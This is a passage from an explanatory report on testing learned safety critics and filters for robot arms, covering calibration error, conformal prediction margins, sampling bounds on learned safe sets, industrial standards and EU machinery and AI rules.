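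To check this, testers sort the predictions into groups and compare each group's average score with its observed violation rate. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) summarises the gaps for its collision predictions as the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | observed rate in group b − average score in group b |

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pushes in four equal groups:

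| Group | Average score | Observed violation rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Second lowest | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Second highest | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Highest scores | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

The average calibration error is 0.06, but the critic underestimates by 0.17 the risk of the most dangerous pushes, which the filter has to stop. For a safety critic, the error near the risk threshold matters more than the average error.

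*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) examined networks that predict whether a system controlled from camera images, such as a small car, will stay safe. The networks' predicted probabilities were often too close to 0 or 1. Calibrating them to match observed frequencies consistently reduced the error, even for predictions far into the future.

Testing a safety critic requires two corrections that testing an ordinary predictor does not. The first is for the discount. Testers should count a violation k steps ahead as γ_risk^k instead of 1 (or γ_risk^(k−1) if the cost label describes the state reached), or even an exact critic will seem to underestimate risk. Tabbara and colleagues made a similar correction for their safety value, which measures the distance from danger instead of a probability. They ran the learned safe policy from each sampled state and calculated the discounted value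 it achieved. They took only one state from each run to avoid counting neighbouring states as separate evidence.

Tests also need to correct for the filter's interventions. When the filter rejects a push, the arm never carries it out, so testers can't observe what it would have done. If they record the recovery policy's safe outcome against the rejected push, an accurate critic will seem to exaggerate the danger. If they leave out rejected pushes, they test the critic only on pushes it scored below the threshold. In simulation, they can save the state, carry out the rejected push and then let the filtered system continue, which is the sequence the score refers to. On a real arm, this would mean deliberately allowing dangerous pushes, so it is practical only where a violation would do no harm.

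A perfectly calibrated critic isn't necessarily useful. If 5 per cent of pushes end in a violation, a critic that scores every push 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish safe pushes from dangerous ones. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* uses temperature scaling, which adjusts all the scores without changing their order. If designers adjust the threshold in the same way, the filter makes the same decisions as before. Calibration helps designers interpret a threshold of 0.3, but it doesn't help the critic detect collisions it used to miss.

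Readers can't calculate the calibration error of SRL-VIC's critic, because the published plots of its scores don't mark which moves broke the force limit. It is unclear whether the developers of any stiffness-learning system have published a calibration error.

### A margin based on past errors

Conformal prediction uses a record of past errors to set a safety margin. Suppose a network predicts the peak force of each push. Engineers make 19 test pushes and record how far each measured peak was above its prediction. They want a margin that covers 90 per cent of pushes, so the permitted miss rate α is 0.1. The margin is the k-th smallest error, where

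k = ⌈(n + 1) · (1 − α)⌉ = ⌈20 · 0.9⌉ = 18

and the brackets mean rounding up. If the two largest errors were 3.2 N and 4.5 N, the 18th smallest is 3.2 N. With a force limit of 20 N, the filter should then accept only pushes with a predicted peak of 16.8 N or less.

This works because the error on a new push under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than 3.2 N. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, because larger errors in the test produce a larger margin. The test pushes and the new push must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

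The guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of test pushes, and an unlucky set gives too small a margin. About one set in twenty gives a margin that covers less than 77 per cent of future pushes if the set has 19 pushes, or less than 88 per cent if it has 999.

The 10 per cent miss rate is also a share of all the pushes the policy proposes, not just those the filter accepts. If the filter accepts one push in five, up to half of the accepted pushes could break the force limit and the guarantee would still hold.

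The guarantee also covers only a single push, not a whole episode. If an episode has 100 pushes and engineers want at most a 1 per cent chance of any violation, they could set α to 0.0001 for each push, which requires at least 9,999 test pushes. They could instead treat each complete episode as one trial, but they would then be counting episodes again.

### Conformal methods on robots

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot handling a bottle should switch to a fallback controller. It sets the switching threshold from runs that ended in a spill, so the guarantee limits the share of spills the monitor misses. Some failure monitors set their threshold from successful runs, which limits false alarms instead.

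The same approach could set a threshold for a force critic. To miss at most 10 per cent of violations, engineers would need at least nine recorded violations, and SRL-VIC's offline data contain 185. But those were staged, and a trained policy causes violations in other places and with other movements. The two kinds are not exchangeable, so the guarantee would not hold for the trained policy.

An insertion experiment in *Audit Before You Commit* (2026) shows both the benefits and the limits of calibration. The robot probes its surroundings before its single insertion attempt, and its model uses the probes to calculate a region that should contain the true situation in 80 per cent of episodes. Before calibration, the region did so in 94 per cent of episodes after one probe but only 77 per cent after eight, as the model became overconfident with more information. Calibration brought coverage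 to within a few percentage points of the target and reduced the average gap between predicted and actual risk from 0.216 to 0.048.

Calibration did not make the robot more successful, however. With five probes, it failed in 25.5 per cent of episodes without calibration and 26.0 per cent with it. Adding a safety margin raised the failure rate to 30.2 per cent. Across 50 random splits of the data, the margin was still too optimistic in 64 per cent of cases, and the researchers describe it as "tuned, not guaranteed".

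Tabbara and colleagues found that a conformal margin can make a system less safe. Their filter switches to the safe policy when the learned safety value is at or below the margin. Violation rates did not fall steadily as the margin grew, as they should have. The filter with the largest of the five margins had a violation rate of 22 per cent. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that it switched too early, while the car was still far from danger, and that the safe policy had rarely trained in such states. Some of the irregularity may also be chance, because they tested each setting only 50 times.

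The margin changed which states the system encountered, undermining the assumption of exchangeability. Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which they fix the margin and test the complete system in new runs. Combining all five filters gave two violations in 50 runs, a rate of 4 per cent, which was slightly worse than the best single filter. This result is compatible with a true rate of up to 12 per cent.

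*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies conformal prediction earlier, during policy training. The method learns a model of the system's dynamics, adds conformal intervals to the model's predictions, and checks whether the system is likely to stay in a safe set for a chosen number of steps. The training objective includes the result of this check, so the policy learns behaviour that passes it.

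### Sampling a learned safe set

For a complicated system, reachability analysis may rely on a neural network to learn which states are safe, but some of the states it classes as safe will be unsafe. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, estimate how many. They draw N random states from the supposed safe set, simulate the learned safe policy from each one, and count the k runs that end in failure. If ε and β satisfy

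Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β

then, with confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the set is unsafe. Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With k = 0 and β = 0.05, this gives the formula for failure-free trials.

Lin and Bansal derive the bound from scenario optimisation, a method that chooses a solution using randomly sampled cases and then bounds how often it can fail in new ones. They also prove that the common form of conformal prediction reduces to a scenario optimisation problem. Using both methods on the same data therefore doesn't give two independent guarantees.

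A simulation of three vehicles avoiding one another produced 731 failures in 3,684,118 samples, which showed with 90 per cent confidence that at most 0.021 per cent of the supposed safe set was unsafe. Allowing some failures in the sample also enlarged the set that could be certified. Its volume rose from 0.56 to 0.81 when the required safety level was reduced from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent.

Millions of samples are practical only in simulation. If each run took ten seconds, a real arm would need about 426 days to complete that many. The bound also applies to states drawn at random from the set, but a robot feeling its way through a maze may spend much of its time near the edge, where errors are more likely.

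Replacing slow simulations with a fast learned model would save time but weaken the evidence. Bousquet's *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (2024) reviews such methods for critical industrial systems. Certification needs a reliable upper bound on the failure probability, and Bousquet concludes that most methods based on a substitute model can't guarantee one. Averaging a safety critic's scores to estimate a failure rate has the same problem, because the average includes the critic's errors, which the tests are supposed to reveal.

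### When friction or materials change

All these limits apply only to the conditions sampled in the tests. In He and Deng's simulated insertions, making the contact 25 per cent stiffer cut the success rate from 86 to 33 per cent. A limit calculated from the original trials would not have predicted this drop.

A small change in conditions can reduce coverage only by a limited amount. If a conformal margin covers 90 per cent of pushes on familiar materials, and one push in ten is now on a new material, overall coverage can fall to 81 per cent at worst. If every push is on the new material, the old tests no longer guarantee any level of coverage.

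Engineers can test a range of frictions and materials by drawing a new combination for each trial from the range they expect in use. The resulting limit applies to that range on average, but not to each material separately. Running 100 trials on five materials gives much weaker evidence, because it samples the effect of material only five times. If the robot is later used on a material outside the range, the engineers have to collect new trials.

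Existing data offer little help because records of contact failures and near misses are scarce for general-purpose robot models, as Zhang and colleagues note in their survey. They call for standard measures of force and violations.

### What industry asks for

Safety functions on industrial machines must meet far stricter requirements. ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades them by their probability of dangerous failure per hour. To show by testing alone that a function fails dangerously at most once per million hours, engineers would need about three million hours without such a failure. That is 342 years for one robot, or about three and a half years for a hundred robots running day and night, and a software change could mean restarting the test.

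By comparison, SRL-VIC's 100 simulated runs covered at most 83 minutes, assuming ten decisions a second and the full 500 actions in every run. With no violations in that time, the upper limit on the violation rate is about two per hour. The two figures differ by a factor of about two million, although they measure different things, since a force violation is not necessarily a dangerous failure.

Manufacturers of conventional safety hardware supplement testing with failure data for each component, duplicate channels and automatic self-checks. This works well for parts that wear out or break at random, but less well for a critic, because its errors are systematic and a duplicate may make the same ones.

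Under ISO/TS 15066, the permitted force also depends on which part of the body the robot touches and whether the contact is a brief impact or sustained pressure. A critic trained on a single force limit doesn't represent these differences.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* cautions against treating a formally checked constraint, a statistically calibrated detector and a human correction as interchangeable evidence. If an engineer needs a failure rate of one per million hours, a detector that catches 90 per cent of violations isn't enough evidence that the robot meets it.

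From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will explicitly cover safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. According to a European Parliament summary, a third party must assess whether these components conform to the rules.

The regulation's section on control systems sets no numerical failure rate. It requires manufacturers to fix the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. The machine may not change its own settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazard, even while it is learning. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and space. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data on the machine's safety-related decisions, and must keep that data for a year.

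A critic that keeps learning while the robot operates, as in Recovery RL, would be hard to reconcile with these rules if it were the safety function. Each update could change which actions pass the filter, and the manufacturer would have to prevent any change that could create a hazard. Freezing the critic avoids this problem, but the critic can then no longer improve through training. It is also unclear whether a frozen critic counts as "self-evolving", because the regulation's definitions do not include the term. Machines designed specifically for research and used temporarily in laboratories are exempt.

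The rules on AI in machinery changed again on 27 July 2026, when an amending law took effect, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The law removed machinery from the direct scope of most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

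In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) of the European Trade Union Confederation object that this leaves workers without AI-specific legal protection until the new rules are ready. They give the Commission's deadline as August 2028. However, the text published by the Council of the EU (2026) also postpones the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, manufacturers of learned safety components will therefore face AI-specific requirements at about the same time as under the postponed AI Act.
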